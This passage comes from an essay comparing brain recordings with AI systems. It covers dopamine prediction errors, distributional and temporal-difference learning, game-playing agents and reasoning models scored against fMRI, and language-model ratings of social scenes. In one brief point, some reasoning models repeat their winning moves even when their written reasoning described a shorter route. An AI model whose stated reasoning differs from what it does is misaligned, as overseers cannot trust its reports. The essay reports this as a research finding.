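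No published study seems to have made the equivalent comparison with brain scores, by training copies of one language model to opposite preferences and running the same encoding model on both. Merlin and Toneva's work is the closest, but they changed the brain score and measured the effect on language ability. Algebraically, the two copies' scores would be identical if the training only reflected the activations along one direction. Real training would also change other things, so the size of any difference is unknown.

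## Dopamine recordings and reward-learning algorithms

Most brain scores come from areas that process pictures and words. The best evidence that brains and artificial systems share mechanisms for reward comes from recordings of neurons that release dopamine. Their firing closely resembles the error signal in temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that many reinforcement learning systems use.

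### The temporal-difference rule

Temporal-difference learning estimates values by comparing each prediction with the next one. With later rewards discounted by γ, the value of a moment is:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Everything after the first term equals γ times the value of the next moment, so V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)]. If the learner's estimates are correct, the two sides agree on average. If they disagree, the learner corrects the earlier estimate by a fraction of the difference, which is the reward prediction error:

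V(t) ← V(t) + α[r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The learner can correct itself at every step, without waiting for the final outcome.

Suppose a light comes on, a short wait follows, and then juice arrives, giving a reward of 1. The learner keeps one value for the light and one for the wait, both starting at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. It can't predict when the next light will come, so the time before the light keeps a value of about 0.

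| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the error occurs when the juice arrives. After learning, it occurs when the light comes on, because the light is the only event the learner still can't predict. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at the time it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

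### Dopamine neurons in monkeys and people

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons that fit this pattern. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

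The dopamine neurons fired the same kind of burst for a morsel of apple as for juice, but not for puffs of air to the hand or drops of salt water in the mouth. So the signal is close to a single number for how much better or worse than expected something was, without any detail about what it was. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, and they suggest that other brain areas identify which reward has arrived.

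People show similar signals. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (Colas, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) reports brain scans of 39 people as they moved through sequences of patterns that ended in money or nothing. Participants chose an action on some steps, and the computer moved on without a choice on others, so the researchers could separate errors in predicting the value of a situation from errors in predicting the value of an action. Signals of errors about situations appeared in the striatum and the substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons. Signals of errors about actions appeared throughout the striatum.

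The resemblance is a little less surprising than it looks, because data on how animals learn inspired the algorithm. A later version offers a more independent test, since machine-learning researchers developed it to improve artificial agents before anyone looked for it in dopamine neurons.

### Learning a spread of possible rewards

Ordinary temporal-difference learning settles on the average reward. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps many value estimates for the same situation, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Each unit holds one estimate, and it multiplies positive prediction errors by one learning rate, α⁺, and negative ones by another, α⁻. If α⁺ is larger than α⁻, the estimate rises more readily than it falls, so it settles above the average.

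For example, suppose a cue leads to 0, 5 or 10 drops of water, each equally often. A unit's estimate stops changing on average when its upward and downward corrections balance. If α⁺ is four times α⁻ (say, 0.8 and 0.2), the estimate settles at 7.5, because 0.8 × (10 − 7.5) = 0.2 × (7.5 + 2.5). If α⁻ is four times α⁺, it settles at 2.5, and if the rates are equal, it settles at 5. When 5 drops arrive, the optimistic unit (7.5) has an error of −2.5, the pessimistic unit (2.5) has an error of +2.5, and the balanced unit has none. If the cue had always led to exactly 5 drops, all the units would have settled at 5, so the spread of their estimates carries information about the risk.

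Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) report in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that this change can at least double the performance of artificial agents. To test whether the brain does something similar, they reanalysed earlier recordings of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, in two groups of mice.

Six mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 neurons, the researchers estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the response changed from below baseline to above it. The standard theory predicts the same reversal point for every neuron, but some neurons reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. Reversal points estimated from one half of the data correlated at 0.58 with those from the other half, so noise can't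 explain the differences. A reward of 5 microlitres significantly raised firing in 13 neurons and significantly lowered it in 10.

The other five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. Ten of 31 neurons responded optimistically to the 50 per cent odour, closer to their response to the 90 per cent odour, and nine responded pessimistically, closer to their response to the 10 per cent odour. Chance would produce about three such neurons in total.

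Distributional learning also predicts that neurons with a steeper response to good surprises than to bad ones will have higher reversal points, and they did. From the reversal points and slopes, Dabney and colleagues reconstructed a reward distribution with several of the real distribution's peaks. Most mice contributed only a few neurons, but the main differences also appeared within the mouse with the most recorded neurons.

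In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024), Muller, Butler and colleagues looked for the same signs in two macaques, which chose between two pictures that signalled different chances of a fixed reward. In anterior cingulate cortex, 41 of 213 neurons encoded prediction errors. These neurons' reversal points correlated at 0.44 between halves of the data and at 0.41 between two different sets of pictures, which suggests that a neuron's optimism concerned a picture's value and not its appearance. Neurons that gave more weight to good surprises again tended to have higher reversal points, with a correlation of 0.41.

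In a second dataset, also from two macaques, the value of each cue changed every five to nine trials, so the researchers could measure learning. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted the activity of anterior cingulate neurons better than a model with a single rate. The balance between a neuron's two rates in one half of the data correlated at 0.62 with the balance in the other half.

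Muller and colleagues found no consistent differences in optimism in lateral prefrontal cortex or in orbitofrontal cortex, where only 7 of 140 neurons encoded prediction errors. They consider these numbers too small to rule the theory in or out there. According to Rolls, orbitofrontal cortex computes how rewarding a stimulus is, so the match between brains and reward-learning algorithms is better established for learning signals than for the assignment of value.

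### The dispute over prediction errors

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine does not signal reward prediction errors at all. On their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back in memory for whatever came before it more often than chance. The animal learns how often the light preceded juice, and can then work out how often juice follows the light using Bayes' rule:

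P(juice | light) = P(light | juice) × P(juice) / P(light)

If the light precedes 80 per cent of juice deliveries, and juice comes in 10 per cent of time windows and the light in 16 per cent, then juice follows the light half the time. In this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The algorithm is called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations).

The two theories agree about most classic experiments, so Jeong's team designed 11 tests on which they disagree. They measured dopamine release in mice with a light-emitting sensor in the nucleus accumbens core, a region where earlier evidence for prediction errors was strongest. All 11 results favoured ANCCR. Four of them show the kind of evidence involved:

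- Mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. Prediction errors should shrink as the animal comes to expect sugar in that setting, but the dopamine response grew.
- When the researchers lengthened the delay between a sound and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the sound didn't change significantly. With discounting, a more distant reward should have made the sound less valuable.
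- During learning, the response did not travel backwards from the sugar to the sound, as the error does in the middle column of the table above. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that another recent study disagrees.
- In a sequence of two cues followed by sugar, they suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived. According to the standard model this should have prevented learning, but every mouse learned.

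A temporal-difference model needs a list of states, the situations to which the animal attaches values, and nobody knows which states a mouse uses. Jeong and colleagues tested the conventional sets of states and say that they can't rule out others, which limits their conclusion. Schultz and colleagues noted in 1997 that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over time.

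The main reply concerns these states. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with an odour, A, that was followed by water three times out of four. Some mice then also received water without warning between trials. They licked less in anticipation after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. Jeong's team had found a similar fall and took it as evidence for ANCCR. Qian's team added a group that received the same extra water, but always after a different odour. These mice kept licking after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell much less.

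In both groups, odour A now preceded only half of the rewards, so looking backwards from each reward to the odour before it doesn't distinguish the groups. Temporal-difference learning can distinguish them if the animal also assigns a value to the gap between trials. With no discounting, the error when odour A appears is the odour's value minus the gap's value. If odour A is worth 0.75 and unannounced water raises the gap's value from 0.1 to 0.4, the error falls from 0.65 to 0.35. When another odour announces the extra water, that odour gains most of the added value and the gap gains little.

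Two findings count against the objection that the researchers simply chose states that gave the right answer. One set of states, which gave the animal a perfect clock for the whole gap, predicted a fall in both groups and so fitted poorly. Qian and colleagues also used temporal-difference learning to train recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, and the networks developed states like those of the best model. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, treats the results as reaffirming the prediction-error theory. The results are good evidence against ANCCR's explanation of this experiment, but they don't by themselves explain why the response to random sugar grew in Jeong's mice.

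Other findings suggest that the simple version of the theory needs additions whichever side is right. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model* that the predictions behind the errors follow several threads at once, whereas the standard model uses a single chain of time points. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) found in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* that new but neutral cues also trigger dopamine release in mice, and that this response fades as the cues become familiar.

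The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes an October 2025 preprint from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, in which mouse dopamine neurons calculate the reward prediction error from the input of one type of neuron in the striatum. In another preprint, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue that brief dopamine bursts directly drive an animal's response to a cue as well as teaching it the cue's value. Uchida is also an author of this preprint, of Qian's study and of Dabney's, so much of the recent support comes from one group and its collaborators.

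If Hennig and colleagues are right, the brain uses the signal in a way that many artificial agents don't. An agent typically uses the error only to adjust its weights, so it will behave the same if engineers stop computing the error after training. An animal might respond less eagerly without the signal. *Putting desire on a budget* describes a long-standing division between theories in which dopamine teaches an animal what is valuable and theories in which it controls how strongly the animal acts on values it has already learned. The second role is closer to motivation as defined here, and temporal-difference learning does little to explain it.

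### Why a shared rule leaves goals open

Even if a monkey's brain and an artificial agent used exactly the same learning rule, that rule would not determine what counts as a reward, because it takes the reward r as an input. In Schultz and colleagues' model, information about reward reaches the dopamine neurons separately from the predictions. Schultz and colleagues note that in engineered systems, rewards and punishments are "determined by design goals".

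For example, two agents might use the same rule with a learning rate of 0.5. Each presses a button twice, and nothing further follows a press, so the error is r − V. Each press gives the first agent a reward of +1 and the second −1.

| Trial | First agent's error | First agent's value for the button | Second agent's error | Second agent's value for the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
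| 2 | +0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

After two trials, the agents' values are 0.75 and −0.75, and their errors on each trial were equal in size and opposite in sign. If each agent can now press the button or do nothing, which is worth 0, the first will press and the second won't. An encoding model could predict one agent's errors perfectly from the other's, as with the reversed tastes discussed earlier.

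The same holds for longer sequences. If two agents start with all values at 0 and have the same experiences except that every reward has the opposite sign, their errors and values also have opposite signs. As with the networks trained on opposite values, the symmetry ends once the agents choose for themselves. On a third trial, the first agent presses the button and the value it has learned for pressing rises to 0.875, while the second agent's value stays at −0.75 because it no longer presses. Distributional learning has a similar symmetry. Reversing the rewards turns each optimistic unit into the mirror image of a pessimistic one, so a population with an even mix of both would look much the same overall.

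Dopamine recordings are more useful than brain scores for finding out what an animal wants, because they contain information that an encoding model discards. A burst means better than expected and a dip means worse, so a burst after juice suggests that the monkey valued the juice. This evidence comes from seeing which events cause bursts. A close match between the neurons and an algorithm adds nothing to it, since the researchers gave juice a positive reward in the algorithm because they already knew that monkeys like juice. Bursts are also less reliable evidence of value than they seem if novel neutral cues cause them. Under ANCCR, punishments count as meaningful events too, so a large response might show only that an event matters to the animal.

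Changing the input can also change what a brain pursues. In experiments that Schultz and colleagues cite, rats with implanted electrodes pressed a bar to stimulate pathways linked to dopamine neurons, and often chose this over food and sex. The rats' learning rule presumably remained the same. A programmer can change an artificial agent's input by editing one line of code. An agent rewarded for points in a video game will pursue points, including in the studies that compare agents with people playing the same games. Reports of prediction-error signals in language models raise the same question of what serves as the reward.

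### What a shared rule does constrain

A shared learning rule makes some aspects of behaviour more alike, such as sensitivity to surprise, whatever the two systems want. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. An agent that uses the same rule should also learn almost nothing about the sound, whether the light predicts something it seeks or something it avoids.

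Systems that share this learning rule can also differ in their attitude to risk. A system might have to choose between a certain amount and a gamble on the cue that leads to 0, 5 or 10 drops. If it acted on its pessimistic unit, it would value the gamble at 2.5 drops and prefer a certain 3. If it acted on its optimistic unit, it would value the gamble at 7.5 and refuse a certain 7. A system's attitude therefore depends on how it combines its units. Dabney and colleagues leave open how the spread affects an animal's choices, but they speculate that an imbalance between responses to good and bad surprises might contribute to depression or addiction. If so, people who share a learning rule could differ in outlook. The macaques in Muller's first experiment chose the likelier reward 98 per cent of the time, which shows that they understood the odds but doesn't show how they would treat a gamble.

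The discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses with delay. With a single γ, which of two delayed rewards someone prefers never changes as both come closer. Suppose γ is 0.6 per day and someone can have £5 today or £8 tomorrow. The £8 is worth 0.6 × 8 = £4.80 today, so they take the £5. If both payments are ten days further away, both values shrink by the same factor, and they still prefer the £5.

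Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) show in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* that the combined discounting of a group of units with different discount factors is hyperbolic. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward d days away is 1/(1 + d). £8 tomorrow is then worth £4, so the agent still prefers £5 today. But £5 in ten days is worth about £0.45 and £8 in eleven days about £0.67, so it prefers the £8. An agent with many discount factors would therefore plan to wait for the larger payment, then switch to the smaller one as it became available.

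Two systems can also have the same γ for different reasons. Jensen gives three interpretations: the agent may care less about later rewards, it may face a constant chance that the situation will end, or its programmers may use γ only to make learning less noisy. In the last case, programmers usually judge the trained agent without discounting, so its γ doesn't reliably show how patient they meant it to be. Even if a person and an agent were equally impatient for the same reason, they could want different things.

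## Brain scans of people playing the same games as artificial agents

Researchers can learn little about what people want by scanning them while they listen to a podcast, because listeners can't win or lose anything. Video games allow a closer comparison because a person and an artificial agent can face the same situations, choose their own moves and collect points. For a reinforcement learning agent, the points are usually the reward. Unlike a network that labels photographs, an agent that plays has to represent which moves are worth making.

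### Atari games and the deep Q-network

Several of these studies use a deep Q-network (DQN), a deep reinforcement learning agent that typically takes in the pixels on the screen. In each situation s it estimates a value Q(s, a) for every possible action a. It learns these estimates by temporal-difference learning, so after each move it shifts its estimate for that move towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

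where max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation s′. Apart from occasional random moves, it takes the action with the highest value.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2020) scanned six people playing three Atari games and used the hidden layers of a DQN to predict their brain activity. Activity in the hidden layers resembled brain activity along the dorsal visual pathway, which processes where things are and how they move, and into posterior parietal cortex. Cross and colleagues describe a series of transformations from pixels towards action and reward, which keep the features that matter for playing and discard other sensory detail.

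The network played much better than the people. In Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, it won by 17.2 points on average, while the six people's averages ranged from losing by 3.1 to winning by 1.5. So a network's hidden layers can resemble a person's brain activity even when the two differ greatly in how well they achieve the game's goal. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* later compared scans of people playing arcade games with three DQNs that differed in design and training method. It also found similarities, and it too studied how the brain turns what is on the screen into a response.

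*Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* compared deep reinforcement learning agents with neurons in mouse cortex. As the agents learned, more of their units came to represent the value of the current situation. In the mice, 22.9 per cent of the neurons tuned to location had tuning that correlated with the value of each position in the arena, compared with 17.9 per cent expected by chance. Chance matches occur because a neuron may prefer a spot that happens to have a high value, whatever the neuron encodes. The excess of five percentage points was statistically reliable but small.

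### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, scanned 32 adults as they learned simple games on a grid. Coloured squares stood for the objects, and players had to find out by trial and error what each one did and how to win. In one game the avatar must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding or killing dangerous creatures. In another it must help other characters get to their food. Each person played six games of nine levels, with one minute per level, and received a bonus based on their best winning score on a randomly chosen level.

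The researchers compared a DQN with EMPA (the Explore–Model–Plan Agent), which learns a theory of each game, a set of explicit rules about what happens when objects meet. EMPA starts with all the rules that the games' programming language allows, updates their probabilities as it plays, and plans by simulating moves under its current theory. EMPA's theory predicted activity in prefrontal cortex better than the DQN did. When the theory changed, the brain's representation of it briefly became stronger, and information seemed to flow from the prefrontal regions to regions further back that update the theory.

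A full theory of one of these games includes what wins a level, so this result comes fairly close to finding a goal in the brain. But it shows only knowledge of the goal, which an opponent trying to stop the player would also need.

### Networks trained from scratch

If an agent resembles a player's brain because it was trained on reward, that training should raise its brain score, and by more than training on something else would. *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* (Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues, 2026) compared three training objectives, including reinforcement learning, in networks with no prior training. The networks' predictions of brain activity were brittle, and an untrained network with the same design did nearly as well as the trained ones. Training to earn points can therefore explain little of the score. Reviewers at the journal eLife called the evidence solid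 for situations like those the networks had trained on.

*Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes a useful extra control, the contents of the game console's memory, which include everything in the game but have no goals. The researchers expected a trained agent to predict brain activity better than an untrained network, and the untrained network to do at least as well as the memory. They also expected all three to do much worse on unfamiliar parts of the game.

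*Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models* describes networks trained, without reward, to copy one person's button presses. They predicted that person's actions with up to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for networks trained on someone else's play. They also predicted the person's brain activity better in motor, somatosensory and visual cortex. The researchers had expected a similar gain in frontoparietal cortex, which is involved in planning, but found no widespread improvement there. If players differed in their goals as well as their movements, the difference would be likely to appear in planning areas, though fMRI may be too noisy to detect it.

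### Reasoning models and the same players

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the recordings from Tomov's 32 players to test a different kind of system: eight large reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. These are language models trained to reason in writing before they answer. A program turned each state of the game into text that listed the objects by colour and position, the score, the inventory and how the last attempt had ended. The models' weights stayed fixed, so anything a model learned about a game came from the text in its context.

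The researchers also built stronger baselines. They found seven errors in the code of Tomov's DQN. One limited its random exploration to two of the six possible actions, and another cut every reward to between −1 and 1, which removed the difference between large and small rewards. They trained a corrected version and added EfficientZero, an agent that learns to predict how the game will change and searches ahead through possible moves.

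To compare behaviour, Botos's team counted the steps each player or model needed for a first win on each level, then measured how far each model's distribution of step counts, on a logarithmic scale, lay from the human one. The distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.65 for the reasoning models, and was 0.49 for EMPA, 3.07 for the DQN and 3.22 for EfficientZero. This measure leaves out levels that a model never solved, which makes weak players look better than they are. People solved 75 per cent of levels, EMPA 64 per cent, the DQN 28 per cent and the reasoning models between 11 and 65 per cent.

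After winning a level, some reasoning models also repeated the winning moves exactly, even when they had described a shorter route in their written reasoning. People mostly did not do this. The habit was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek ones.

The team measured brain scores in 21 of the 32 players. They also ran three of the models on the other 11 and found no significant difference. In visual areas, the strongest reasoning models reached a correlation of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement learning baseline stayed below 0.015. Correlations were smaller in parietal, frontal and motor cortex and in the striatum, but the reasoning models still scored roughly ten times as high as the baselines. Trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as copies with random weights, which did about as well as the reinforcement learning agents.

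These correlations are small, and Botos and colleagues had no noise ceiling to compare them with. Each player's moves determine what that player sees, so the stimuli don't repeat. On the first level of one game, 14 of the 21 players had made a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step.

The agents trained with rewards for points in these games predicted brain activity worst, and models that had never received that reward predicted it best. If sharing a player's aim improved the predictions, one would expect the opposite. The test is weak, though, because the reasoning models were also much larger and had learned about the world from text, and either advantage could have hidden a benefit from shared reward. Among the reasoning models, playing ability didn't explain how well they predicted brain activity. DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most levels but did so less well than the Qwen models, and a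 mid-sized Qwen model was the best predictor.

### What the models were doing when the researchers read their activations

To get a brain score, the researchers needed activations that matched what each person saw, so the models couldn't play their own games. Botos's team used this procedure instead:

1. They took the states of the game that a player had seen in the scanner and turned each into the same kind of text the models got when playing.
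2. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of that text, before it had written anything.
3. They reset the model's context, so nothing carried over to the next state.
4. They fitted a regression that also included the player's button presses, the game and level, and the time, and they credited the model only with what its own features added.

At the time of measurement, the model had read a description of the game but hadn't reasoned about it or chosen a move. When the researchers let the models play without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18 per cent of levels, down from 65 per cent. The brain scores therefore come from models in roughly the condition in which they play poorly.

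Further checks support a narrow reading of the match. Shuffling the order of the activations in time lowered the scores a lot, so the match depended on what was happening in the game at each moment. Cutting the history of earlier observations to a tenth lowered the scores only modestly. Prompts with the complete rules, including how to win, produced about the same scores as prompts with almost no information about the games. Botos and colleagues conclude that they measured how similarly the models and the players represent the state of the game, not planning or learning.

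The result for the striatum looks the most relevant to motivation, because part of the striatum responds to unexpected reward. But the models' text input included the score and the outcome of the last attempt, while the deep reinforcement learning agents received only a grid of objects. A model could help predict a response to winning just because its input included the win. None of the team's controls removed the score from the text, so it's unclear how much of the gap between the models and the agents in the striatum depends on the score.

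EfficientZero allowed a more direct comparison because it has a separate module that estimates future reward. The researchers extracted features from all four of its modules. In the visual areas, where the gap was largest, the module that encodes the screen was the best of the four at predicting brain activity.

### Models that recommend a move

In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used the recordings of all 32 players. They gave the models frames from each player's game and prompted them for either a next move and a reason, or a step-by-step analysis followed by a recommended move. Two of the models were vision-language models, which process pictures and text, and two others were action models, which were further trained to operate graphical interfaces. Unlike Botos's team, they read the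 activations at the end of the model's answer, after it had recommended a move.

Across the whole cortex, the main vision-language model reached a correlation of 0.047 and the main action model 0.045, compared with 0.013 for a set of eight signals from EMPA and 0.005 for the DQN. One of the EMPA signals was its expected reward, the closest to a value estimate in the comparison. With no prompt, the two models scored 0.029 and 0.027. The lead over EMPA shrank to between 0.006 and 0.011 after the researchers corrected for the similarity of neighbouring scans. The analysis covered only the surface of the cortex, so it left out the striatum.

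Action training changed which information matched the brain without changing the overall score. The researchers fitted encoding models with the features from each prompt alone and from both together to work out what each prompt added. For the vision-language model, the action prompt uniquely accounted for 12.4 per cent of the explained variance and the reasoning prompt for 9.5 per cent. For the action model, the shares were 25.6 and −8.2 per cent. A negative share means adding the reasoning features made predictions of held-out data worse. The imbalance was largest in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements.

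This result is not evidence that the action model had the same goal as the players. The two models' recommended moves matched the player's own between 18 and 36 per cent of the time, depending on the game, while guessing evenly among the available actions would match 20 or 25 per cent of the time. The models never played, and Oota and colleagues note that reward and win rate are therefore "not defined" for them. The regression also had no term for button presses, so some of the match in motor areas could come from the players' finger movements.

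The paper also describes its features inconsistently. In the methods section they change with every scan, or every two seconds, but in an appendix they are constant within each level. If the appendix is right, the scores mostly reflect differences between levels and provide very little information about how anyone chose a move.

### Where the aim came from

In all the studies with reinforcement learning agents, the programmers decided what the agents would pursue. Tomov's players tried to win because the experimenters asked them to play and paid them more for higher scores. The researchers built the shared aim into the experiment, so finding that both systems sought points isn't a discovery about either. A value signal in a player's brain that matched an agent's would be evidence of shared motivation only if the signal depended on what the agent was pursuing.

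A value signal often doesn't depend on which outcome an agent is rewarded for. Suppose an avatar can step onto a square between a door and a pit, and its next move will take it into one of them and end the game. One agent gets +1 for the door and −1 for the pit, the other gets the reverse, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Move | Value for the agent rewarded for the door | Value for the agent rewarded for the pit |
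|---|---|---|
| Step onto the square in between | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Then go through the door | 1 | −1 |
| Then jump into the pit | −1 | 1 |

The first step is worth 0.9 times as much as the best move that follows, and the best move is worth 1 to each agent. The two value signals are therefore equal until the last move, even though the agents are rewarded for opposite endings. In the earlier examples, reversing the rewards reversed the signal because the learners had no choice about what came next. A brain area that tracked how promising a player's situation was could match both agents equally well for most of the game.

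In these studies, the best evidence that a model pursues anything is how it plays. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 received a prompt that listed only the possible actions and the reply format. It worked out which coloured object it controlled, compared the distances to two others, and headed for the nearer one. After it died from touching a gold object, it considered whether gold was an enemy. That looks a lot like trying to win. But the game's reports used words such as "won" and "died", and the human text that models are trained on includes many accounts of people trying to win games. We can't tell from the scans whether the model would still try if winning meant giving something up, because that depends on what it chooses.

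One variation in the recordings could be informative. Later levels of the game about feeding other characters change the win condition, so the player has to eat the food after the others have processed it. A brain area that represents the food should respond much as before, while an area that represents the player's goal should respond differently. Researchers could check whether a model's features change in the same way. Because the experimenters chose both goals, this would test whether the brain and the model keep track of a goal alike, but not whether either would have chosen it.

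## Language model features and brain activity in social, emotional and moral tasks

People playing a game in a scanner pursue whatever goal the experimenter sets, but they care about a crying child or a theft without being told to. Brain recordings of people thinking about how others feel and behave might therefore reveal more about their own motivations. Researchers have compared several sets of such recordings with artificial neural networks.

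Judging a scene is different from having a stake in it, much as representing value is different from being driven by it. Two football fans who support opposite teams can both tell that a penalty has delighted the striker and upset the goalkeeper, even though one wanted the goal and the other didn't. For each study, it helps to ask whether the result would change if the viewers, or the network, wanted the opposite outcome. If it wouldn't, the result is evidence only about judgments.

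### Rating the people in film clips

Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, had an OpenAI model rate 468 film stills and 234 short clips on 138 social features, ranging from visible actions, such as crying, to personality traits and states of mind. Despite the title, the final results come from GPT-4.1. The model couldn't process video directly, so it received eight frames and a speech transcript for each clip. The researchers averaged five rounds of its ratings and compared them with ratings from 2,254 people.

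For the clips, the model's ratings of a feature correlated with the average human rating at 0.74 on average. A single person's ratings correlated at 0.66 with the average of the other raters, and the averages of two groups of five people correlated at 0.81 with each other. So the model was closer to the consensus than a typical individual, but not as close as a small group. It did best on crying (0.93) and worst on ignoring someone (0.27). It did considerably worse than a single person on only a few features, including "wanting something".

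The researchers then used the ratings to analyse brain scans of 97 people who had watched a series of similar clips. For each feature, they ran one regression on the scans with the human ratings and another with the model's ratings, without using the model's activations. Each regression gave a weight for every voxel, and the two maps of weights had an average correlation of 0.92.

A correlation of 0.92 between maps may look surprisingly high when the ratings themselves agree at only 0.74, but it takes little more than decent ratings to produce it. Write the model's rating as x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²)e, where x is the human rating, e is an error unrelated to it, ρ is their correlation, and all three have a variance of 1. Each voxel's weight then becomes

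β′ = ρβ + √(1 − ρ²)ε

where β is the weight that the human ratings give and ε is the weight that the error alone would give. Suppose ρ is 0.74, and ε is unrelated to β and varies a third as much across the brain. The correlation between the two maps is then 0.74/√(0.74² + 0.45/9), or about 0.96. So the brain comparison shows that the model's ratings could replace people's in this kind of analysis, which is the use that Santavirta's team proposes. It doesn't show that the model processes the clips as a brain does.

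None of these results would change much if a viewer sided with the villain, since the raters were judging what a scene contained. The researchers reduced the ratings to a few main dimensions, the first of which, in the human data, ran from unpleasant to pleasant. They compared the model's dimensions with the human ones using absolute correlations, because the sign of such a dimension is arbitrary, so this comparison couldn't detect whether the model had pleasant and unpleasant reversed. The separate ratings do have a sign, and on those the model and the raters mostly agreed about which scenes were pleasant.

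The model also refused to rate some items, and a refusal is more like a choice than a rating is. In all five rounds it returned nothing for 17 stills and 6 clips, most of which contained sex. Santavirta and colleagues attribute such refusals to content moderation. They left these items out of the analysis, so the similarity figures do not reflect the clearest difference between the model's behavior and people's.

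Li (2025), in *Brain–AI Alignment in Naturalistic Movies*, used a similar method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scans of 176 people. Gemini rated 293 clips, each about 20 seconds long, on 11 dimensions, including threat, arousal (how intense a scene is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is). The ratings predicted activity well in temporal, medial parietal and lateral frontal cortex, but explained little in the insula. The insula receives signals about the state of the body, so we might expect a viewer's own fear or excitement to affect it. The weak result there fits the idea that the ratings encode judgments about a scene and miss the viewer's stake in it, but a single score per dimension for 20 seconds of film may be too coarse to predict insula activity.

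Li's successful predictions may also be somewhat inflated. The regression trained on every clip except the one it was predicting, but each clip overlapped the one before it by half and the one after it by half. Nearly all the scans for a clip in the middle of a film excerpt therefore also appeared in the training data.

### Likeable and unlikeable people

In *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, Alcalá-López, Mei and colleagues (2024) compared brain activity with a model's activations instead of its ratings. They scanned 30 people listening to short definitions of 36 personality traits. Half of the definitions described likeable people, such as someone who naturally does good to others, and half described unlikeable people, such as someone who always wants more and never shares. After each definition, participants had two seconds to imagine a person of their choice behaving that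 way.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the activity in small spheres of tissue whether a trait was desirable. It did better than chance in many parts of the brain, including the temporal lobes, the cingulate cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is part of the valuation circuitry. They also ran the definitions through a Spanish version of GPT-2 and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare its eighth layer with the brain. The significant matches were in the temporal lobes, around auditory cortex and extending forwards, mainly in areas that process sound and language rather than in the valuation circuitry.

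GPT-2's activations did contain some information about desirability. A classifier using them scored 0.62 at separating definitions of desirable and undesirable traits, and 0.74 at separating definitions of emotional and unemotional ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the brain, desirability was easier to decode than emotionality. Alcalá-López and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 matches a language-like representation of the traits but misses the personal experience that people draw on when they imagine someone.

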